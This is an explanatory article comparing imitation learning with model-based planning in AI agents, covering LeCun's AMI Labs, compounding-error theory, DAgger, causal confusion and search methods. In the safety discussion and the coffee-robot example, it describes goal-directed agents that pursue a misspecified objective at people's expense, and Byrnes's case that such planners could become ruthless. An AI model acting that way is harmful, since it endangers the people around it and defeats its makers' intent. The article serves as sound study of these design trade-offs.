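# Planning by predicting consequences versus imitating humans in AI agents

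## Two ways for an agent to choose its actions

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, usually over many steps and without a person approving each one. Examples include a warehouse robot and a program that writes and runs software for a user. Engineers can make an agent choose its next action in two broad ways. With imitation, they train it to do what a person would probably do in the same situation. With planning, the agent predicts what each available action would lead to and takes the one with the best predicted result. Researchers disagree about which method produces more capable agents and which produces safer ones.

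Suppose a robot is carrying a full cup of hot coffee across a kitchen. A person is standing at the counter with their back to the robot, and the shortest route runs close behind them.

Suppose the robot's makers trained it to copy people. They recorded volunteers carrying cups through kitchens and trained a neural network to output the volunteer's next movement for each camera image. People carrying hot drinks usually steer wide of someone's back, so the robot does too, though nothing in its computation represents a spill or a burn. If the recordings include nothing like this kitchen, the network will still output a movement, but it may not be a careful one.

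Now suppose the makers built a planner. This robot uses a learned model of how kitchens behave to predict what would happen if it went straight past the person, went around the table, or stopped and waited. The model predicts that on the straight route the person may step back into the cup. A scoring rule marks that outcome as bad, so the robot goes around the table. The planner accounts for the burn only if its model has learned that people step backwards and its scoring rule counts a scalded person as a bad result. If the rule scored only how soon the coffee arrives, the same planner would send the robot straight past the person, and better predictions wouldn't change that.

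Both robots take the same route through this kitchen, so a bystander could not tell by watching which one is copying humans and which one is planning. This makes it harder to settle much of the argument, which is over which kind of agent today's systems are.

### Terms and notation

The state, $s_t$, is the agent's description of its situation at step $t$. For the robot, this is where the cup, the person and the furniture are. The action, $a_t$, is what the agent does at that step, such as a small movement of the wheels or arm.

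A policy is a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that goes straight from state to action:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t)$$

The copying robot uses a policy to choose its actions. One way to get a policy is imitation, which means adjusting a network until its output in each recorded state matches what the demonstrator did there.

A world model is a learned function that takes the current state and a possible action and returns a prediction of the next state. The hat marks the prediction:

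$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

On its own, $f$ chooses nothing. Choosing takes an objective, or cost, which gives each predicted state a score, with lower scores for better outcomes:

$$C(\hat{s}_{t+1})$$

Planning puts the two together. The agent searches for the action whose predicted outcome has the lowest cost:

$$a_t = \arg\min_a \, C(f(s_t, a))$$

A practical planner usually looks several steps ahead, feeding each predicted state back into $f$ along with the next action in the sequence.

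Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment or a grader returns a number called the reward, $r_t$, and training changes the policy so that the total comes out higher on average:

$$\text{maximise the average of } r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots$$

An agent trained purely by reward doesn't fit neatly into a choice between copying and planning. It imitates nobody, but it may still choose actions directly from the current state, without predicting their results, because the consequences of its earlier actions already shaped its policy during training. A fair amount of the confusion in this debate comes from overlooking such agents.

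A language-model agent is a large language model, a network trained first of all to continue human text, that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives a plain account of the set-up in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: a piece of software called a scaffold hands the model its tools and manages the loop of interaction. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, and the result joins the text that the model continues next. In symbols,

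$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the whole text so far, instructions and results included, and the $\sim$ means that the agent draws its action from a range of options with different probabilities. In form this is a policy. What people argue about is whether it is only a policy.

### LeCun's version of the choice

Yann LeCun, a New York University computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, described this choice in a lecture at Brown University on April 1, 2026. A slide in LeCun's *World Models* (2026) lists two ways to build an agentic system. The first is "action prediction", which maps state to action with no reasoning and "no way to imagine the effect of actions". LeCun wrote that this is how agents based on language models work "(or don't work)". The second is planning, in which the system uses a world model to predict the consequences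 of actions and searches for actions that accomplish the task. LeCun presented planning as the method used by the systems of his company, AMI Labs. In the notation above, the first method is $\pi(s_t)$ and the second is the search over $C(f(s_t, a))$.

LeCun made the claim a little less strongly when speaking. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told the audience that "almost none" of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without predicting the outcome might be dangerous.

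Both halves of the slide are open to dispute, beginning with the half about language models. These systems now commonly write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and that reasoning can include a guess at what a command will do. Silver and Sutton (2025), who are critical of imitation, make this point in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that an agent may use a language model's internal computation "to simulate and evaluate the consequences" of actions while it plans. Developers also now apply reinforcement learning after training on human text, so the finished policy no longer purely imitates humans. In LeCun's favour, Silver and Sutton's essay, published in April 2025, also criticised current systems for answering requests at once and being unable to measure or optimise the future effects of their actions. That was a fair description of a chatbot, but it fits much less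 well for an agent that spends hours running code and reading the errors.

The half about planning is harder to check. LeCun's slides show robots and simulated agents planning with research models, some of which date from his years at Meta, but AMI Labs has no product that outsiders could compare with the diagram. *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, as saying in September that it was in a "research and building phase". The planner on the slides also differs less from a policy than the heading suggests, because its diagram includes a component for proposing actions, which could itself be a trained policy. LeCun advises colleagues to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, in which the agent plans a short sequence of actions,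 carries out the first, observes the result and plans again. But he would still use reinforcement learning when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the critic, a network that estimates the cost still to come after the plan ends.

Researchers use the term "world model" in different ways. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, quotes Fei-Fei Li, founder of the start-up World Labs, calling it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". Li writes about models that learn the structure of space and time, including how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. In his slides, LeCun explicitly excludes video generators and world simulators. For him, a world model must take an action as input and should predict an abstract summary of the outcome, leaving out most of the detail.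 The function $f$ above also takes an action as input, but its prediction need not be abstract, since a planner could in principle use a model that predicts every pixel.

### Who holds what

LeCun has started a company to pursue planning. After twelve years at Meta, he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, followed in January 2026, with its headquarters in Paris (Becher, *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, 2026). LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, who once worked under him at Meta, is chief executive. On March 10 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, about €890 million, and was operating in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore (AMI Labs, *Official launch*, 2026). Investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money (Bloomberg, *Yann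 LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026).

AMI Labs says on its website that its main goal is to build systems that understand the real world, where data from cameras and other sensors is continuous and noisy. Its world models are meant to let an agent predict the consequences of its actions and plan a sequence of actions to accomplish a task, "subject to safety guardrails". A guardrail here is an added penalty or constraint that rules out plans with unsafe predicted outcomes, whatever the task. The company's intended uses include industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare.

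Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, share LeCun's low opinion of imitation but disagree with him about what should replace it. They want agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measured effects in the world. They include world models and planning as one way to connect an agent's thinking to reality, but their approach centres on reinforcement learning, which LeCun tells his colleagues to give up.

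Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of possible future AI that resembles the brain, agrees that imitation will not carry AI far beyond human knowledge. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), he argues that planners and reinforcement-learning agents are more dangerous because they search for whatever actions maximise the objective. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Much like LeCun, he thinks today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating human text in the first stage of training. A commenter under the essay objects that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of that training, and that evidence from before the shift may not hold for long. The objection seems right, though reinforcement learning could take up more of the training without accounting for more of the models' ability.

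Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, distrusts both kinds of agent. He proposes a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own and could be used to vet agents' actions.

### Why the question is live in 2026

A few years ago this was mostly a debate about how to design future machines, but language-model agents have since begun to do long pieces of real work. METR tracks this with a time horizon, the length of task at which an agent would succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long human experts take on the same tasks, so the horizon reflects how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The error range on the twelve-hour estimate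 was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few tasks that long. In May METR added a warning to its chart that it could not reliably measure horizons above sixteen hours.

METR then built harder tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from them in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, says some abilities are still growing exponentially while work that calls for judgment lags behind. When METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful. The same report credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

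These results cast some doubt on LeCun's slide. Either action prediction is enough for software work that takes an expert a day, or language-model agents do more than predict actions. LeCun could accept the first possibility and keep most of his position, since he grants that AI writes code and passes exams, and objects that it cannot clear a dinner table. But "or don't work" would then be too strong, at least for software. If he accepted the second, he would have to change the diagram.

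### Three questions that get run together

People who argue about imitation and planning are often answering different questions. One of those questions is which kind of agent is more capable, and the answer depends on the task. Programming has automatic checks and a vast number of human examples, while cooking has much less of either, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

Another question is which kind is easier to control. VentureBeat quotes LeCun saying of his sort of world model that "you can give them goals", and that by construction the systems can do nothing except accomplish them. Byrnes considers the same property dangerous, because a machine that can only accomplish its goal will do so at the expense of everything its makers forgot to include in that goal. The coffee robot with the badly chosen scoring rule is a small example. The copying robot has a different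 weakness, which is that its makers have only recordings and no rule they can inspect or correct.

Neither capability nor safety settles which kind of agent companies will build. According to O'Brien, investors are committing trillions of dollars to the leading developers of language models, compared with one billion for AMI Labs. Becher reports that LeBrun expected AMI Labs to need about a year before it had anything usable in a product. Byrnes thinks the commercial rewards for AI that can found companies and invent new sciences are so large that somebody will build strongly goal-directed systems whether or not anyone has made them safe. The winning design could also combine the two approaches, for example with a language model that proposes actions and a predictor that checks them.

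Whether planning is more capable than imitation, whether it is safer, and which approach will win the market are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. AMI Labs advertises planning and safety together, so a reader could easily take an argument for one as an argument for the other. Byrnes accepts much of LeCun's case on capability but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about safety. Someone could also think planners are easier to control but expect imitators to win the market because the training data already exists.

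## Imitation: doing what a demonstrator would do

The copying robot in the kitchen learned from recordings of volunteers. For training purposes a recording is a list of pairs, each holding a state $s_i$ that a volunteer was in and the action $a_i$ that the volunteer took there. Behaviour cloning, the plainest form of imitation, fits a network to those pairs much as engineers fit a network to labelled photographs. The network gives every possible action a probability, and training lowers the loss

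$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

over the $N$ recorded steps. If the network gave the volunteer's actual movement a probability of 0.9, that step adds 0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The consequences of the movement appear nowhere in the formula, so a volunteer who spilled the coffee counts exactly as much as one who didn't, unless somebody removes the bad recordings first.

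### Language models as copiers of writers

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, uses the same loss. Take the sentence "The kettle is hot". Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; suppose there are four here. Whoever wrote the sentence had "The kettle is" on the page and chose "hot" next. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the writer is the demonstrator, so the sentence yields four training pairs. The model's probability for the whole sentence is the product of its four next-token probabilities:

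$$\pi(x_1,\dots,x_4)=\prod_{t=1}^{4}\pi(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Taking the negative log turns the product into a sum, and dividing that sum by four gives $L$. Making human text more probable is therefore the same calculation as cloning human writers. To produce text, the model draws a token, adds it to the end and takes the longer text as its next state.

The correspondence has two gaps. First, the recorded state can leave out part of what the demonstrator acted on. The writer may have been looking at a kettle, while the model gets only the words. Second, the earlier tokens always come from a human during training, but in use they come from the model itself. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls this second gap by its old name, exposure bias. Exposure bias causes most of the problems described below.

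### Inferring goals and asking for approval

Inverse reinforcement learning is an alternative to cloning in which the learner infers a reward that would explain the demonstrator's actions, then pursues that reward. A robot trained this way might infer that the volunteers were avoiding burns, then take a route that avoids burns better than any they took. It can also infer the wrong goal, such as walking near tables.

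In approval, the agent proposes several actions, and a person, or a network trained on people's ratings, picks the one that looks best. This requires no demonstrations, and the chosen action may be one that no human would have thought of. It may also only look good to the rater. The rest of this section covers cloning, because the theorems and LeCun's best-known argument are about agents that learn only from demonstrations.

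### Why small errors compound

Suppose a network has learned to steer a car from recordings of a careful driver, and a slight error makes the car drift towards the kerb. The driver never let that happen, so the recordings contain no example of steering back, and the network's next output is more likely to be wrong than its last. This is distribution shift caused by the agent's own error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound. Suppose the copier picks a wrong action with probability $e$ in the situations the demonstrator visits, the task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over the whole task the chance of a first error is at most $eT$. After it the copier may be somewhere unfamiliar and pay the full cost on all remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

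$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + eT^2$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the copier and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator.

Take $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$. If each error caused one bad step and the copier then carried on normally, the expected number of bad steps would be $eT = 1$. The bound allows up to $eT^2 = 100$, which is the entire task, so it rules nothing out here. If the copier goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers, the expected number is about 37. The increase from 1 to 37 comes entirely from what happens after the first error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that on some problems the number of bad steps does grow quadratically with $T$ for a copier with error rate $e$.

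### DAgger: labelling the copier's own mistakes

The same paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let that policy act, so that it visits its own states, mistakes included.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again on everything, and return to step 2.

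After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of about $ueT$, where $e$ is now the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits, and $u$ is the most extra cost that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. On a wide road $u$ is small, so the extra cost grows linearly with $T$ and falls back to around 1 in the running example. Beside a cliff $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger then guarantees no better growth than plain cloning. The new $e$ may also be higher than the old one, because the policy has to handle a wider range of situations.

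Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. With plain cloning, more laps of human driving made no difference to how often the kart fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., a player trained by plain cloning tended to get stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator always jumped from well back, so the data had no examples of Mario standing right up against an obstacle.

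The Mario demonstrator was a planning program, not a human. It had access to the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what each button press would do. The policy trained to imitate it acquired some of the planner's skill, even though the policy itself makes no predictions. In principle, then, a policy trained by imitation can contain the results of planning, but it can't make a new plan when it meets something new.

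DAgger's drawback is that a demonstrator has to stay available to label states, some of which are odd and would be hard to judge from a still image.

### Later theory: words and movements

Cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty even without extra labels. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra, who studied cloning with the log loss given above. Their bound uses the error per demonstration, whereas the older bound uses the error per step. If the copier departs from the demonstrator somewhere in an episode with probability $\delta$, and the total reward for an episode varies by at most $R$, the copier loses at most $\delta R$ on average. Longer demonstrations also contain more labelled steps, so doubling $T$ can halve the per-step error for the same number of demonstrations, leaving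 $\delta$ unchanged.

The loss is independent of the horizon only under certain conditions. The network must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy, and the difficulty of learning that policy must not grow with the length of the task, which usually means using one network for all steps. $R$ must also stay fixed as tasks get longer, as it does when the only reward is for finishing. If every step earns a reward, $R$ grows with $T$ and so does the loss. The cleanest version of the result also assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Ross and Bagnell held $e$ constant while $T$ grew, so the two results don't conflict.

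Both results depend on the copier being exactly right most of the time. That is possible with words or chess moves, but a steering angle is a real number, and a network's output will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz and colleagues built a family of problems in which the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effects of a small push die away by themselves. They proved that on these problems any smooth, deterministic copier still makes a larger error in use than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Adding random noise of the same size everywhere doesn't help, and neither does inverse reinforcement learning if the learner can't act in the environment.

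In the proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator, and cannot tell from the data which one it is. Steering that stabilises the first system destabilises the second. However the learner imitates, its corrections therefore push the wrong way in one of the two systems, and each error enlarges the next. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning drifted so badly that moving at random, or not moving at all, ended with smaller errors.

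The theorem describes a worst case that can be avoided in several ways. A policy can commit to a short sequence of actions before observing again, which roboticists call action chunking. It can also draw its actions from a richer distribution, as diffusion policies do by refining random noise into an action. In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and adding chunking improved it further. Ordinary cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path. But if the system itself is unstable, there are problems on which no method that learns only from demonstrations can keep its error from growing exponentially.

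The proof also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. A learner that did know could avoid the blow-up, though perhaps only with an impractical amount of computation. This is one of the better arguments for world models in robotics, since a world model supplies that knowledge. The argument doesn't apply to language models, because their actions are discrete.

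### LeCun's argument about long answers

LeCun has made a stronger claim about language models. In posts reproduced on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he defines $e$ as the probability that any generated token leaves "the tree of 'correct' answers". An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

For $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$ this is 0.37, and for $n = 1000$ it is about 0.00004. LeCun adds that training can make $e$ smaller but cannot remove the problem, and that the solution is to stop generating answers one token after another. He still argued this on September 10, 2025, when he told a New York University seminar that such models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

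The algebra is correct, so the dispute is over the premises. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and an error can never be repaired. LeCun himself concedes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that independence is "a very strong assumption".

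The premise about repair matters most. Suppose an answer goes off track with probability 0.01 per step, as before, but gets back on track with probability 0.1 per step once it is off. After 100 steps it is on track with probability 0.91, and it stays near that level however long the answer gets. Even a recovery rate of 0.01, equal to the error rate, raises the probability after 100 steps to 0.57, from 0.37 without recovery. Miranda proposes fitting a model of this kind to real systems whose work passes through an automatic checker, but reports no measurements yet.

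Whether a wrong token ruins the output also depends on how the output is judged. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this. If the output must match a target exactly, a single wrong token makes it fail, but if only the meaning counts, it fails when the model commits to a meaning it cannot recover from. Most slips in ordinary prose don't commit the model to such a meaning.

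Uneven error rates alone do little to answer LeCun's argument. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context and that these carry most of the risk of error. But if a hundred-token answer still has one expected error, and all the risk falls on nine key tokens, each fails with probability 0.11. The chance of an answer with no errors is then 0.35, no better than if the risk were spread evenly. Arbuzov and colleagues predict that accuracy falls more slowly with length because they assume that the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text. That is plausible for many documents, but they have not measured it, and they describe their account as a synthesis of other people's results.

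Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the best experiment on these premises in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named a word at every turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but without written reasoning, even the best of the initial group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error.

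They then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. With a history full of mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 fell well below its level with a correct history, even in larger models. So errors are not independent, and at first this dependence makes matters worse than LeCun's formula predicts. In this nearly pure case of compounding error from imitation, a network trained to continue text tends to follow a run of wrong sums with more wrong sums.

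The effect vanished in Qwen3 models that write out reasoning before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing text towards getting the task right, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the record no longer held their earlier reasoning. Asking ordinary models to check their answers did not fully fix the problem.

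In a separate test of how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. If every addition had the same chance of error and any error made the answer wrong, GPT-5's figure would imply a failure rate of about one in ten thousand per addition. These models write far more tokens when they reason than when they answer directly. Under LeCun's formula with $e$ fixed, the extra length should have made them less accurate, but it made them more accurate. The task is artificial, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that length itself makes answers wrong.

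However, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that many models fail to fix a mistake in their own output, although they fix the identical mistake when a user presents it. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Appending "Wait" to the faulty output often triggered a correction, so the models had the ability but weren't using it. An agent that runs code has an advantage here because the error message comes from outside the model.

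For whole tasks, the counterpart of LeCun's formula is a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Ord proposed this as a fit to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If this holds, METR's 50% time horizon is a half-life, and the 80% horizon is about a third as long. By 2026 Ord had concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on, but this is also unsettled. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that pooled results cannot show such a fall. If an agent faces a high constant risk on some tasks and a low one on others, the runs that last a long time without failing are mostly on low-risk tasks, so the average risk appears to fall even though the risk on each task stays the same.

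LeCun's argument is stronger without the formula. In the discussion thread *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, one commenter replies to the objection that models can revise their work by pointing out that an imitator still needs examples of recovery. The commenter suggests that forum posts are full of people correcting themselves, while scientific papers hide the false starts, so an imitator should stay coherent longer when writing forum posts than when writing papers. The Mario example showed the same problem. It limits cloning from polished human text, and developers can address it with recorded corrections, outside checks or reinforcement learning, which they already use. It gives no reason to think that producing one token at a time is the flaw.

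### Causal confusion

An imitator can also learn the right actions for the wrong reasons. Suppose a network learns to copy a driver from video in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore a pedestrian in the road. It would still match the driver closely on recorded drives. But when the network drives, the light comes on only once the car brakes, so the network never starts braking.

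De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine tested this in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They trained two sets of models to imitate Atari players, one using the ordinary screen and the other using a screen with the player's previous action printed on it as a number. Players often repeat their last action, so the number helped predict the next one. Both sets of models predicted unseen demonstrations about equally well, but those given the number scored worse when they played. During play, the number showed the model's own last action, even when that action was a mistake. Because the researchers added the number deliberately, the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

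More data of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because the clue and the action occur together in all of it. To reveal it, the copier has to act, or someone has to ask the demonstrator about situations where one occurs without the other. The problem affects how engineers build robots today. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys robot policies that map camera images and an instruction to movements. It gives false cues as one reason why most of these policies use only current observations rather than past ones as well.

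### Whether a copier can beat its demonstrators

A model that perfectly imitates the members of a chess club, choosing each move as often as they do, plays like a member picked at random, blunders included. It can still beat every member if it always plays its most probable move instead. Suppose that in some position six players in ten find the good move and the other four each make a different mistake. The model will then play the good move every time, which amounts to taking a majority vote.

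Zhang and colleagues found this effect in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a network only on the moves of online chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. When it nearly always chose its most probable move, it played at a rating of around 1500, which is still an amateur's rating. A network trained on players rated up to 1300 also ended up near 1500, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly surpass that rating. The researchers attribute this to the stronger players' games having less of the variety that voting needs.

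Language models show the same pattern. Arbuzov and colleagues cite work in which taking the majority answer from several attempts raised a model's score, without further training, by 17.9 points on school math problems. Voting removes errors that differ from one attempt to the next. It doesn't help when every attempt is missing the same fact, and it would discard a brilliant move that only one player in a hundred finds.

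An imitator can also surpass any one demonstrator in breadth of knowledge, since no single person has read everything a language model was trained on. It is hard to tell from current systems how much further imitation alone can go, because their developers add reinforcement learning after pretraining. Voting and breadth both recombine what demonstrators already did. An agent has to try a move that no demonstrator played, or predict its consequences, to find out whether it is any good.

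## Planning with a learned world model

An agent that plans several steps ahead looks for the actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ whose predicted states have the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\hat{s}_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\hat{s}_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{s}_1 = s_1$$

The sensors supply only $s_1$, and every later state is a prediction.

Suppose the coffee robot's model returns these predictions for three plans:

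| Plan | Time until the coffee arrives | Probability of contact with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Straight past the person | 8 seconds | 0.30 |
| Around the table | 14 seconds | 0.01 |
| Wait until the person has gone | 20 seconds | 0 |

If the only penalty is 1 per second, the plans' penalties are 8, 14 and 20, and the robot goes straight. The predicted 30% chance of contact doesn't affect the choice, because the penalty depends only on time.

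The table of three named routes leaves out most of the planning work, because a real planner has to find such routes itself among sequences of motor commands. At four commands a second, the route around the table is a sequence of 56 commands.

### Model-predictive control

A robot that plans once and then acts without checking its sensors can fail when something happens that its model didn't predict. Under model-predictive control, a robot carries out only the first action or two of each plan, then discards the rest and plans again from its latest sensor readings. If somebody pushes a chair into its path, the next plan starts from a state that includes the chair.

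Engineers usually keep $T$, how far ahead the planner looks, small, which can leave the target out of range. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) illustrates this with a planner that predicts five steps ahead when the target is twenty steps away, so no predicted state can reach it. Similarly, if a coffee robot looks only five seconds ahead, none of its three plans delivers the coffee in that time, so all three have the same cost of 5.

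A critic, the network that estimates the cost still to come, breaks the tie. The planner adds the critic's estimate for the last predicted state, $V(\hat{s}_{T+1})$, to the sum above. If the critic estimates 3 more seconds on the straight route, 9 around the table and 15 for waiting, the totals are 8, 14 and 20 again. TD-MPC2, one of the systems that *stable-worldmodel* (2026) describes, plans this way, with a critic learned from rewards.

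### Three ways to search

The cross-entropy method searches by sampling. The planner draws, say, 300 random command sequences, runs the world model on each and keeps the 30 with the lowest cost. It works out the average and spread of each command across those 30, draws 300 new sequences from bell curves with those averages and spreads, and repeats until the sequences hardly differ. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) plans with this method. The method only runs the model forwards, so it still works when the cost has sudden jumps. But averaging can produce a bad plan. If half of the best sequences pass a table on the left and half on the right, their average runs into the table, and the search recovers only after settling on one side.

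Gradient descent lowers the cost by following its slope downhill. A neural-network model is differentiable, which means software can calculate how the total cost would change if any one command changed slightly. For example, a robot might start at position 0 on a straight track and receive two commands, each moving it forward by a number of metres. The cost is $(\hat{s}_3 - 10)^2$, the squared distance between its predicted final position and the 10-metre mark. With both commands at 0, the cost is 100 and its slope with respect to each command is −20. Shifting each command downhill by a tenth of that slope raises both to 2 and lowers the cost to 36. A second step raises them to 3.2 and lowers the cost to about 13.

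This search works well when the cost decreases smoothly towards the goal, but it can get stuck in a local minimum that is not the best plan. Planners commonly reduce this risk by starting from many different action sequences. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes planners that start with 25 to 800 sequences and refine them for 30 to 90 rounds.

Tree search suits an agent with a small set of actions, such as the legal moves in a board game. The best-known system that combines tree search with a learned model is MuZero, from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero turns the board into a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a move, its network predicts the next hidden state and any reward. It also estimates how good the new position is and which moves are worth trying from there.

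MuZero's search builds a tree from the current position. On each pass, it follows a path down the tree, favoring moves that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, and adds one new position at the end. It then uses the network's estimate for that position to update every move on the path. After a fixed number of passes, MuZero normally plays the move that the search visited most often. It was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi and achieved the best results at the time on Atari games, although nobody had programmed the rules into its model.

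Planning with a model is much older than these systems. LeCun traces it to the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure of 1962, from optimal control, where engineers generally wrote the equations for $f$ themselves. Sutton's Dyna (1991) learned its model from experience and practised on both real and imagined steps. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) revived the idea for deep learning. They trained a network to compress and predict video-game frames, then trained a small controller on top, in one game entirely inside the network's predictions. MuZero came a year later. The Dreamer agents of the same period also learn from imagined outcomes, but use them to train a policy. In systems of this kind, as Maes and colleagues point out, the finished agent acts from its policy and no longer needs the world model, so an agent can have a world model and still not plan.

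### Learning the model

A world model can learn from the same kind of recordings as an imitator, but it learns what the actions caused, so the recordings don't have to show anyone doing the task well. Maes and colleagues require only that the recordings cover enough of the ways the environment can behave. For example, a recording of a volunteer spilling coffee can help the model learn which actions cause spills, even though a robot shouldn't copy it.

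A world model can predict the next camera image pixel by pixel. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, objects that much of an image is unpredictable and doesn't matter. No model can predict where every leaf on a windblown tree will go, and planning doesn't require that information. Pixel prediction can also produce blurry images. If a person may step left or right, the single image with the lowest average squared error shows a faint person on both sides.

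The blur argument is weaker than it used to be because it applies to models that output one average image, whereas modern video generators sample one possible future at a time and draw it sharply. The objection about wasted effort still stands, but it shows that the approach is inefficient rather than unworkable. Zhu (2026) makes the general point in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a model only has to capture what its purpose requires, as a weather model does.

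LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts in representation space. An encoder turns each image $o_t$ into a short list of numbers, $z_t = \text{enc}(o_t)$, and a predictor estimates the next list from the current one and the action. Training lowers the prediction error

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \text{pred}(z_t, a_t) - \text{enc}(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

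The encoder can leave out the leaves, since nothing in the loss asks for them back.

The loss doesn't require the encoder to represent the person or the cup either. Because the encoder produces both the input and the target, it can reduce the error to zero by giving every image the same list of numbers. Researchers call this collapse. A planner can't use a collapsed model to choose between plans, because every predicted state looks identical to the goal and they all get the same score.

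There are several ways to prevent collapse. DINO-WM, an earlier planner that LeCun helped to build, uses an encoder trained beforehand on other images and freezes it. MuZero avoids the problem by training its hidden states to predict rewards and good moves, but that requires a reward. LeWorldModel trains the encoder and predictor together, without rewards, and adds a single extra term called SIGReg (short for Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer):

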